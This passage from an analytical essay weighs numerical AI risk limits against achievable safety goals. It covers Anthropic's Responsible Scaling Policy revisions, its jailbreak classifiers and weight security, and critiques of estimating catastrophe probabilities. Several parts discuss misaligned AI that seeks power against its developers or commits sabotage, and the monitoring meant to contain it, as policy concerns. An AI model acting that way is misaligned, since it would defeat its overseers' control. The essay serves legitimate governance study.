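4. Choose a measurable sign of danger, usually a score on a test of capability, and set the threshold at which safeguards must be in place.
5. Work out how effective the safeguards must be at that threshold to keep the risk within its share of the budget. This is the mitigation objective.
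6. Find safeguards that meet the objective, and keep measuring both the capability and the safeguards. If the objective is out of reach, put development on hold.

In one fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, must be protected against theft well enough to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

The logic fits in one inequality. Let *R*(*c*, *m*) be the estimated risk from a model with capability *c* and safeguards *m*, and let *T* be the tolerance:

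*R*(*c*, *m*) ≤ *T*

Fixing any two of the three quantities determines the limit on the third. Suppose a model without safeguards would create a 4% yearly chance of some disaster. If the tolerance is 1%, safeguards must remove at least three-quarters of the risk. If the tolerance is 1 in 100 million, they may leave at most one part in 4 million of it. The same easy calculation gives a precise mitigation objective in both cases, whether or not anyone knows how to meet it.

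The procedure therefore breaks down at the sixth step when no mitigation is known. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that few mitigations exist for the gravest risks, so in practice developers have to take *m* as given and vary *c*. They can then use the inequality to find the most capable model that is still safe enough, but not to learn how to build a more powerful one safely.

Loss of control is the hardest case. Once a model is capable of causing serious harm, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence that it won't, but as of early 2025 they knew of no method that could provide a high degree of assurance for large language models. They ask developers to have "credible plans" for developing such a method and to state the assumptions behind those plans. But a plan does not reduce *R*, so if a company may continue because it has one, the tolerance no longer limits the risk it takes. Otherwise,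 the company must stop development until the research succeeds.

### Did the number come before the means?

Advocates of a numerical limit often cite aviation and nuclear power, which both have strict limits. For AI, it matters whether regulators set those limits before or after engineers knew how to meet them.

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues calculate that this is once in about 114,000 years for a single aircraft flying without a break. The guidance they cite dates from 1988, three decades after the Boeing 707 entered service. According to the European guidance, AMC 25.1309, the figure is based on the safety record aircraft had already achieved. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to failures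 in the aircraft's systems. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they limited all such failures together to one per 10 million flight hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of that limit.

Automatic landing in Britain is a better precedent. In the early 1960s the Air Registration Board, which certified British aircraft, required that automatic landing cause a fatal accident no more than about once in 10 million landings, roughly ten times safer than the existing record for landings. A government research unit had been landing aircraft automatically for years, but no equipment was reliable enough to meet the limit. Engineers met it by installing two or three copies of critical systems, so that no single fault could cause a crash. The Trident airliner first landed automatically with paying passengers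 in 1965. The number came before the means of meeting it and shaped the design, although the engineers already had a working prototype and a good idea of how it might fail.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted its safety goals in 1986, when about 100 commercial reactors were already running. One goal was that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' existing risk of accidental death. That limit is a value judgement that no engineer could have derived from reactor design. But the commission set it 11 years after a major government study estimated the chance of a meltdown, and seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. As Koessler and colleagues describe, the commission uses its goals to judge whether existing plants need new safety requirements.

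Behrens and Özcan found that several dangerous industries adopted risk thresholds and formal assessment surprisingly late, often after an accident that drew public attention. The United States, for example, introduced safety procedures for federal dams in 1978, after several had failed. They see this delay as a reason for AI regulators to act sooner. The nuclear industry's experience is also somewhat encouraging. According to *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, its early risk estimates were poor, but publishing them exposed the methods to criticism, and both the estimates and the safety of reactors improved.

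In all three cases, engineers already had some idea how to approach the number when the regulator set it. The precedents support Russell's view that public authorities should decide what is acceptable and that developers should have to prove they meet it. They give much weaker support to the hope that setting a number will lead developers to discover an unknown technique. Medicine may be a closer match for the stricter part of Russell's view. A company may not sell a drug it cannot show to be safe enough, even if nobody knows how to make a safer one for that disease. But drug regulators do this without a single numerical limit, and a drug can be tested on a few thousand patients before everyone else is exposed to it.

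### Goals that nobody may ever reach

A risk target might be worth setting even if nobody ever meets it. Edvardsson Björnberg's *Utopian Goals* considers four objections to such goals before cautiously defending them. The objections are that these goals are too vague to guide action, that they are too unrealistic to be worth pursuing, that they are counterproductive because repeated failure discourages people, and that it is wrong to demand the impossible.

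The complaint about vagueness largely does not apply to a numerical limit, and the other complaints can be partly answered. People can do a great deal of good while working toward a goal they never reach, an assumption behind Sweden's Vision Zero, and intermediate goals can keep them from becoming discouraged. A government can also ask for progress without blaming anyone for missing the final figure.

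In *Cautious Utopias*, Baard and Edvardsson Björnberg (2015) propose goals for long-term environmental policy that are between utopian and realistic. People should believe they can achieve such a goal, though they need not be certain, and should be willing to revise it as circumstances or their wishes change. A risk limit of 1 in 100 million could be such a goal for somebody who thinks a safe way of building AI exists but has not been found. However, a company that wants to abandon its target can abuse the freedom to revise it by claiming to be adjusting to new knowledge.

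These defences apply to aspirations much better than to thresholds. Suppose researchers reduced a system's yearly chance of causing extinction from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. That would be major progress towards an aspiration, but if the law allowed only 1 in 100 million, the system would still be 10,000 times too dangerous to release. The value of partial success is therefore a good reason to announce a demanding goal, but not a reason to make permission to release a system depend on meeting it.

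### When the number amounts to a ban

Critics object that a limit nobody can meet is in effect a ban, and some advocates accept this. Stellar Moments reports that Russell suggested today's method of building AI, training an enormous network that nobody understands, may not be feasible if it cannot support the guarantees people need. On this view, the limit would rule out one way of building AI and leave developers free to look for another.

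Others ask for the ban directly. In October 2025, Russell, Nobel laureates and celebrities signed a letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until experts agree it can be done safely, according to The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025). Another signatory, writing for RUSI, a British defence think tank, calls preventing its development outright the "common-sense response" and adds a second condition, widespread public consent. Neither condition involves a number. Such a ban avoids having to measure a probability of 1 in 100 million, but somebody would still have to decide when the experts agreed and what counted as safe.

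How long either measure would last depends on whether a safe method exists. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell says that superintelligence can be made safe, but only by "a long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry is not following. The article contrasts his view with that of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who see no way to make a system both superintelligent and safe. If Russell is right, a strict limit would delay superintelligence and direct money to the research that could end the delay. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, the limit would in effect be permanent and would prevent the disaster they expect.

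Forbidding systems that miss the limit would mean losing whatever good they might have done, including any diseases they might have cured. That loss should count in deciding how much risk is acceptable, and someone who thinks it large enough may reasonably prefer a looser limit. But in Russell's view, a company's complaint that it cannot meet the limit gives the public no reason to accept more danger.

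## The case for setting only targets thought achievable

Holden Karnofsky judges a target by the work it leads people to do. He helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, joined Anthropic in January 2025, and led the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) that took effect in February 2026. He calls a public goal a "forcing function" when it makes a company do safety work it would otherwise put off. In his account of the rewrite, such goals work best when they are ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial. A goal is robustly beneficial if reaching it would still look worthwhile after circumstances change and would be worth more than anything else the same people could have done.

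He compares the company to someone running five kilometres, who will finish sooner by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

Russell and Karnofsky disagree partly because they want targets for different purposes. Russell's limit would decide whether anyone may release a system, so it does not matter how hard the limit is to meet. Karnofsky sets goals for a company that intends to keep building, and he wants the most risk reduction for a given burden on the business. He fears that burdensome rules with modest benefits would take up safety staff's time, tempt people to obey only the letter of the rules, and turn others against safety policies in general. He grants that things might be different with broad political support for treating AI like nuclear power.

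Achievable goals may also spread more easily. Karnofsky observes that policymakers care a great deal about feasibility and more readily require what companies already do. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and its competitors became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. By then companies had shown that they could write such frameworks, but none had shown that it could keep the risk of catastrophe below a stated figure. Neither California's law nor the EU's code sets such a figure.

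### Working back from acceptable risk

Anthropic's early RSPs were not quantitative risk targets, because they gave no acceptable probability of catastrophe. Anthropic still started from the result it wanted, which was to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and then worked out what safeguards that would take as models grew more capable. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) and promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

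Karnofsky originally supported this method. He assumed that companies would object to anything impossible, and that some goals that looked impossible might prove achievable because the field was moving so fast. Even when a goal seemed out of reach, he thought it was useful for people to agree that it was desirable, start work, and figure something out later. People have much the same hopes for a numerical limit with no known way to meet it. Karnofsky did not expect people to treat the goals as firm promises that Anthropic could hardly revise.

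Anthropic's commitment to pause had exceptions from the start. According to Williams and Freund, a footnote in the first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception, which let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the widespread impression that it had committed to pause in all circumstances.

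The company also loosened some rules after failing to meet them. In its public log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had designed some tests without accounting for a required safety margin in computing power. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. These lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but in each case it also decided how to change the requirement it had missed.

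### The safeguards Anthropic managed to build

Anthropic put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good enough case that its models posed little risk of helping novices make chemical or biological weapons. One goal was to resist jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get help that a model should refuse. The other was to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without any safeguards.

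Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have become as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the RSP. Researchers prioritised Constitutional Classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's responses, largely because the policy required results. Much of the remaining work was organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests had been blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling the models ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous, but a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate.

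Anthropic also published a report on the safeguards. Karnofsky later noticed that when somebody proposed weakening a safeguard, colleagues would often point out that the company would have to explain the change in the next update.

Karnofsky's account is the best evidence in the RSP's history that a public safety goal can produce new work. He is an insider with a stake in the policy, and nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without it. He is also unsure whether resisting jailbreaks on a narrow set of topics deserved so much effort. Still, he describes how the goal changed particular decisions, which is more persuasive than noting only that the safeguards came after the policy.

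The same history also creates a difficulty for his view. Karnofsky writes that the jailbreak goal was achievable, "at least, it turned out". By October 2024, Anthropic could describe four layers of planned safeguards: access controls, real-time classifiers, slower monitoring afterwards, and rapid response to new jailbreaks. But when Anthropic first adopted the policy in September 2023, it was much less clear that such safeguards would work, and a company that insisted on confidence beforehand might never have set the goal.

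Security went less well, partly because staff disagreed about what ASL-3 required. Some thought that even sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others wanted only to stop less capable thieves, and he thinks Anthropic could probably have done that without its most demanding new measures. One of those measures limited how much data could leave the company's systems, since the weights are very large files. He thinks the policy led Anthropic to expand its security work, but worries that the goal may not have been what he calls robustly beneficial, because the focus on weights drew attention away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against a wider range of attacks.

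On 14 May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The only insiders the earlier text did not require the company to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. The change may have sensibly corrected an unrealistic goal, but it also means that Anthropic reached the goal partly by redefining it.

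### The higher levels

ASL-4 and ASL-5 were much harder to meet, and Anthropic had never defined them in detail. Karnofsky says people generally took them to require Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed attackers, and perhaps to resist their jailbreaks too. Those requirements would apply once models could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop weapons, or dramatically speed up AI research. When he wrote in February 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years.

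Karnofsky found the goals "daunting and abstract", and the urgency that had driven ASL-3 was gone. Anthropic could try long shots that would probably waste a lot of effort, or improve security step by step and hope that it would not have to meet the requirements soon. RAND, an American research organisation, had defined five security levels for protecting model weights. It judged that the highest, SL5, was not currently possible and would probably require help from national security agencies.

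Karnofsky is even less certain about how to keep a highly capable AI system from seeking power against its developers' wishes than about how to prevent theft, which is a more familiar problem. Much of the research is exploratory, and some of the dangers may not appear until systems are very advanced. He thinks researchers may come to understand the problem well, perhaps with AI's help, or may be left with only an educated guess about the risk.

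Anthropic could have complied with the higher levels by pausing development, potentially for years, or by restricting its models to very limited settings. Karnofsky rejected these options because he thought Anthropic would do more harm than good by slowing down alone. By "achievable", he therefore means achievable while roughly keeping up with competitors. He would have the company set a different goal, while Russell would have it slow down.

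### Pressure on the people assessing risk

Karnofsky also complains that unachievable goals made it harder to assess risk honestly. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, the RSP would require it to pause or slow down, which would be very damaging. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic actually made unreasonable decisions, but he disliked having to make them under that pressure.

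The pressure matters most when evidence is ambiguous. Suppose tests suggest a 60% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A company may readily assume the model has crossed it if the only consequence is having to publish a report. But if admitting this would halt its main business, the company has a strong reason to order more tests and then favour results that suggest the model is still below the threshold.

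Anthropic was close to this position in early 2026. One of its thresholds was a model's ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than the company liked. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of misaligned models, and it had already promised similar reports for its most capable models. Two weeks after the announcement, version 3 of the RSP removed the threshold.

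The threshold that replaced it is close to one that would have triggered the strictest safeguards under the old policy. Anthropic considers it met if AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) illustrates the doubling. If developers normally achieve a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold gain in efficiency over some period, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such periods give

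9 × 9 = 81

so twice the rate of progress would mean about an 81-fold gain in the time that used to produce a ninefold one.

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that it had met this threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the declaration appeared on 10 November in a filing for the company's stock market flotation and was based on expectations about future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows the company to act on what it expects.

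This may support Karnofsky, because Anthropic made the admission once it no longer forced a pause, and before its released models had clearly reached the threshold. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks to investors, so the change in policy may not explain the admission. The disputes also continued despite the lower stakes. In a public report in August, Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although METR agreed that they posed little catastrophic risk. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of Anthropic's report, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models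 had not crossed the threshold by then.

### What version 3 changed

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections but turned the stricter requirements into recommendations for the whole industry. It now promises to do certain things whatever its competitors do. As for the recommendations, it says in Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The table shows how far the promises and the recommendations differ.

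| Capability or use | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Make a strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the threat | Make the same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security close to RAND's SL4 |
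| Misaligned AI with access to sensitive systems | Report on abilities, tendencies, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong argument that AI will not commit sabotage that greatly raises the odds of a later catastrophe |
| Dramatically faster AI research | Fund ambitious security research, record and monitor AI development, and test models' alignment | Make a strong argument that even state-backed attackers, insiders and the models themselves are unlikely to cause catastrophe |

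RAND's SL4, its second-highest security level, is meant to stop states from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry in the first and third rows but doesn't guarantee it. The gap is very wide in the fourth row, because a company can fund security research without securing anything, while the recommendation would require protection even against the company's own chief executive.

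There is still no known way to meet the recommendations. Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would make the model safe. It therefore asks for a "strong argument" and leaves the method open, much as Russell would. Unlike Russell, it sets no numerical target. It also wants outside bodies to judge the arguments, ideally bodies with legal authority over every relevant developer.

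Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of its goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic says these goals are not hard commitments, but it promises to grade its progress openly. Karnofsky says the company asked the people who would do the work whether they thought each goal was feasible. One goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that matched the combined efforts of everyone in its public reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had "moderate confidence" and a technical path in mind when it set this goal, with a deadline of 1 January 2027.

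The Roadmap allows work on problems that nobody knows how to solve. One early goal was to launch "moonshot" research projects into unprecedented levels of security. Anthropic could be confident of launching these projects without knowing whether they would succeed. In effect, Anthropic replaced an obligation to reach a very high level of security with an obligation to look for ways to reach it.

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports on its models' abilities, its safeguards and the overall level of risk. Williams and Freund describe these as more thorough than the documents companies usually publish with a new model, because they can cover models used only inside Anthropic and explain why it decided to proceed. If Anthropic proceeds partly because competitors pose similar risks, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

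### The argument about competitors

Anthropic's main public reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. In Version 3.4, it argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It adds that this had not yet happened.

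The argument needs more than the fact that rivals would continue. Suppose a careful company's models create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe and two rivals' models create a 3% chance each. If the chances are independent, the total is

1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.97 ≈ 6.9%

If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total risk falls to about 5.9%. Stopping would make the world less safe only if it raised each rival's risk above roughly 3.5%. That might happen if the rivals lost access to new safety methods or felt less pressure to behave well. But a careful company in the lead can also make its rivals hurry. Amodei (2026) admits in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead accelerates the field, but argues that Anthropic's example leads other companies to adopt safer practices.

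Karnofsky thinks at least some competitors would see a pause at Anthropic as an opportunity. He therefore rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that everyone cooperate. He also thinks a company is more credible when it proposes that everyone slow down if it has a good chance of winning.

A pause might still help by alerting governments, but Karnofsky expects a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that risk is low but cannot yet convince others that it is high. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that its models seriously increased the risk from weapons, despite running a large randomised trial. He thinks that if it had stopped work then, most people would have seen a false alarm, and other developers would have found it easier to raise money and recruit staff. He believes a pause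 could be right in some future circumstances but doubts anyone can specify them well enough now to make a binding promise.

Anthropic has since asked for a pause that would bind its rivals too. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that the company wanted several well-resourced developers to agree on what would trigger and end the pause and who would oversee it. Russell also wants a limit that applies to everyone, but he and Anthropic differ over what a company should do while no such limit exists.

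### Who decides what is achievable

One objection is that a company can make a goal unachievable by declining to pay for it. It can spend too little on security, find that it will miss the goal, and replace it with an easier one that it calls more realistic. Under version 3, Anthropic chooses its goals, assesses its own progress, and decides most of what to withhold from the public. Williams and Freund compare this to a pupil grading their own homework. They suggest that Anthropic could at least have promised a minimum level of staffing or investment for its Roadmap, since it could keep that promise even if the research failed.

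Karnofsky replies that the old commitments never had the force that critics attribute to them. He says staff worked hard to meet them, though not at the expense of every other objective. They did so because everybody knew that the leadership had publicly endorsed the goals and would be embarrassed to miss them, and he thinks the Roadmap can create the same pressure. Anthropic also promises to try not to weaken goals merely because it has failed to meet them. In response to the objection that Anthropic can change its policy at will, he notes that he began pushing for version 3 in February 2025 and needed a year to get it. That is evidence of friction within Anthropic, but weak evidence about a company whose staff care less about safety.

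Some forum commenters thought the new arrangements failed to address the main problem. One argued that voluntary ways of gathering information about risk would not stop Anthropic or its competitors from training and releasing ever more powerful models, which the commenter said was what they most wanted to do. Version 3 does leave decisions about training and release to the company. Williams and Freund also feared at first that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have caused far more public alarm than publishing a report that admits high risk and justifies going ahead.

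Williams and Freund became more positive after considering the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and fallen behind. It could have formally kept the promise and then used the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to exaggerate how little its models added to the danger. Or it could drop the promise openly, as it did. Williams and Freund preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. This is a reasonable defence of being honest about a weak commitment, but it gives no reason to think the remaining commitments are strong enough.

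Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls even the best practice that Anthropic hopes to spread "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). In an earlier post, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that the company looks very good if careful work with its present approach can solve the problem, but that the outlook is grim for everyone if the problem is much harder. A company that sets only achievable goals could meet all of them and still leave most of the danger in place. Karnofsky sees value in partial reductions of risk because he does not think the choice is between drastic improvement and near-certain disaster, but he agrees that voluntary policies cannot make the risk very low.

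Critics also worry that if the first developer to publish a safety framework drops its most demanding promise as the relevant capabilities approach, others may conclude that they can do the same. Williams and Freund feared that competitors would copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. xAI dropped its two numerical limits by the end of June, but it was rewriting its framework to follow the EU's code, so Anthropic's example may not have been the cause. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment to drop the promise would have set a worse example, by showing that a company can discard its policy as soon as it becomes inconvenient. He also expects companies with little interest in safety to abandon such promises whatever Anthropic does.

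If one company cannot make AI safe alone, it arguably has a special duty to seek rules that bind everyone. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that anyone who chooses to build superintelligence because others will do so anyway must do everything possible to change those circumstances. One forum commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more disappointed that Karnofsky seemed to disclaim responsibility for the lack of regulation. Karnofsky hoped regulators would conclude, as he does, that they cannot leave the matter to the companies. Anthropic's lobbying has had a mixed reception. Mowshowitz thought a draft bill that leaked in October 2026 was not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law. The following month, Amodei proposed federal rules, including limits on the speed of AI development, and wrote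 that states should mostly remain free to go further.

Anthropic has also slowed down voluntarily since dropping its promise to pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to protect the weights and improve alignment work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

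The delay weakens the claim that it is never viable for one company to slow down alone. Karnofsky's prediction was narrower, since he doubted only that any leading company would slow down significantly because a policy of this kind required it. Version 3 did not require the delay. Anthropic had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it is equally free to resume.

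## The case against steering by catastrophe probabilities

Some critics reject limits on the probability of an AI catastrophe because they think nobody can estimate that probability well enough to base policy on it. Others want numerical limits but object to AI companies choosing them. The two groups would replace today's thresholds with very different things, though people often group them together as sceptics.

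### Three ways to get a probability

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue the first position in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They write that if they announced an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years, readers would ask for evidence. They believe a state should not restrict people's freedom based on a belief that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose probability supports such a restriction must therefore be able to justify that probability to a sceptic, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of only three ways to do that.

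One way to estimate a probability is to count how often similar things have happened. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class takes judgement, since the insurer could use everyone in the same city or only people of the same age with the same type of car. The answers might differ by 20%, which is good enough for selling insurance. Forecasters estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro in 2015 had a harder choice, because no country had ever left. They could look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions. For extinction from AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence of whether anyone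 will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Another way is to calculate the probability from a model of the causes. This works for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones nobody has seen, and physics gives a rough idea of how big an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. There is no comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but those estimates rest on much weaker assumptions and don't address loss of control.

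That leaves expert judgement. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade each other. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ran from 0.25% to 12%. The forecasters' median was 0.38%. Few people changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Narayanan and Kapoor found that the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligence.

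Recent estimates are higher but no better supported. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, as saying that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade is above 10%. Buck Shlegeris, another safety researcher, gives a "maybe 20%" chance that misaligned AI will disrupt normal life within a year, including through wars and released bioweapons as well as death. Both offered these figures as personal opinions.

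A forecaster's track record is almost no evidence of how well they predict rare events, though it would normally be a reason to trust them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine somebody who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a forecast below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another, to have a 95% chance of ranking this person below a perfect forecaster. They also suspect that estimates of AI catastrophe are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to become safety researchers or forecasters.

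Officials may also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would call someone an optimist only if their estimate were about a thousand times lower.

How much this matters depends on the target. Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year comes to about 1 in 1.3 million over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100. The forecasters' median is nearly 5,000 times higher, so people who disagree by a factor of 100 can still agree that the risk is over the limit, though some of the lowest quarter of forecasters, whose answers were close to zero, might not. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that these estimates are guesses, so agreement among them is not evidence.

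Their objection is much more damaging to a target such as cutting the risk tenfold. The middle half of the AI experts' answers spans a factor of 48, so a tenfold improvement could easily go unnoticed amid the disagreement. A reader who commented on the essay added that it is unclear what the risk from AI would be without any safety work, and hence how much of it a policy has removed. Nobody causes asteroids, so we can estimate the danger if people do nothing and how much a defence would reduce it. But AI exists only because people build it, and companies make their models more controllable partly because customers want that.

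### Measurement problems in company frameworks

Most companies use capability thresholds instead of estimating probabilities, but thresholds have measurement problems of their own. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats the first version of Anthropic's RSP as a measuring instrument. Nobody can observe catastrophic risk directly, so Anthropic inferred it from test results and sorted its models into AI Safety Levels. Such an instrument should be valid (it measures what it is supposed to) and reliable (different assessors get the same result).

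Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, identifies six problems:

- Anthropic assessed models one at a time, so several models could each pass and still be dangerous together.
- It counted only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which leaves out indirect harm, such as an AI arms race that leads to war.
- It did not define the higher safety levels, so it could put off the hardest decisions.
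- It drew the line for a catastrophe at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars without justifying either figure.
- It relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous results out of a model. Their failure does not show that everyone else will fail.
- Nobody was accountable if Anthropic placed a model in too low a level.

The fourth problem applies to any numerical target. If nobody has explained why the threshold is 10,000 deaths and not 100,000, a company can argue for the higher figure to put its system in a less strict category.

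Anthropic has rewritten the policy several times since then, but Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that thresholds differ so much between companies that third parties still struggle to verify whether a model has crossed one. Kasirzadeh wants international groups from several disciplines to justify the numbers, with larger safety margins at the higher levels and regulators overseeing the result. She does not conclude that companies should give up thresholds.

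### Policies that work without the number

Narayanan and Kapoor say governments should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they reject the usual method of multiplying each outcome's probability by its value and choosing the policy with the best total. They argue that it is unclear even whether restricting AI would help or hurt, and that if extinction is treated as infinitely bad, the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.

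They recommend resilience, which is society's capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their "no regret" measures include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of AI accidents, protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. A later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), gives examples from security. When worms spread across the early internet and caused billions of dollars in damage, people paid for reports of software flaws, automated software testing, and got better at installing fixes, rather than restricting access to computers. Against biological attacks, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which would also hinder attackers who don't use AI.

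Progress on such measures is fairly easy to check. A government can count the DNA suppliers that screen their orders, although it cannot say how much each additional supplier reduces the chance of a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the measures require coordination among many agencies, which the US government has handled badly. They also accept that restricting access to a powerful model may help briefly while defenders prepare.

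Another reader's comment on their first essay asked whether the uncertainty applies in both directions. If governments should check that a policy helps when the risk is tiny, they should also check that it is adequate when the risk is large. If Shlegeris's 20% is right, programmes that take years to protect hospitals and power grids would come too late, and most of them are designed to stop human attackers, not a system that has escaped control. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that concentrating AI in a few companies would probably make catastrophe more likely, since society would be unprepared if a model leaked or a safety method failed. They can argue for this without a probability, and it may well be true, but it is still a confident claim about a risk that they say nobody can estimate.

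### Who chooses the limit

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, oppose the numerical limits that developers set for themselves and want public authorities to set them instead. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of the AI industry. They begin with Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped to found probabilistic risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should estimate a risk and that, in a democracy, society should decide whether to accept it. He thought leaving this decision to experts was a sign of autocracy. For nuclear power he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, or 1 in 10,000, based on the ordinary risks that people already accept. Britain uses the same upper limit for people near a nuclear plant.

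No public body has set such a tolerance for AI. Khlaaf and West argue that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own instead, justifying them with a race with China and "existential" dangers that Khlaaf and West consider speculative. They call this "safety revisionism" because developers keep the vocabulary of safety engineering but change its meaning.

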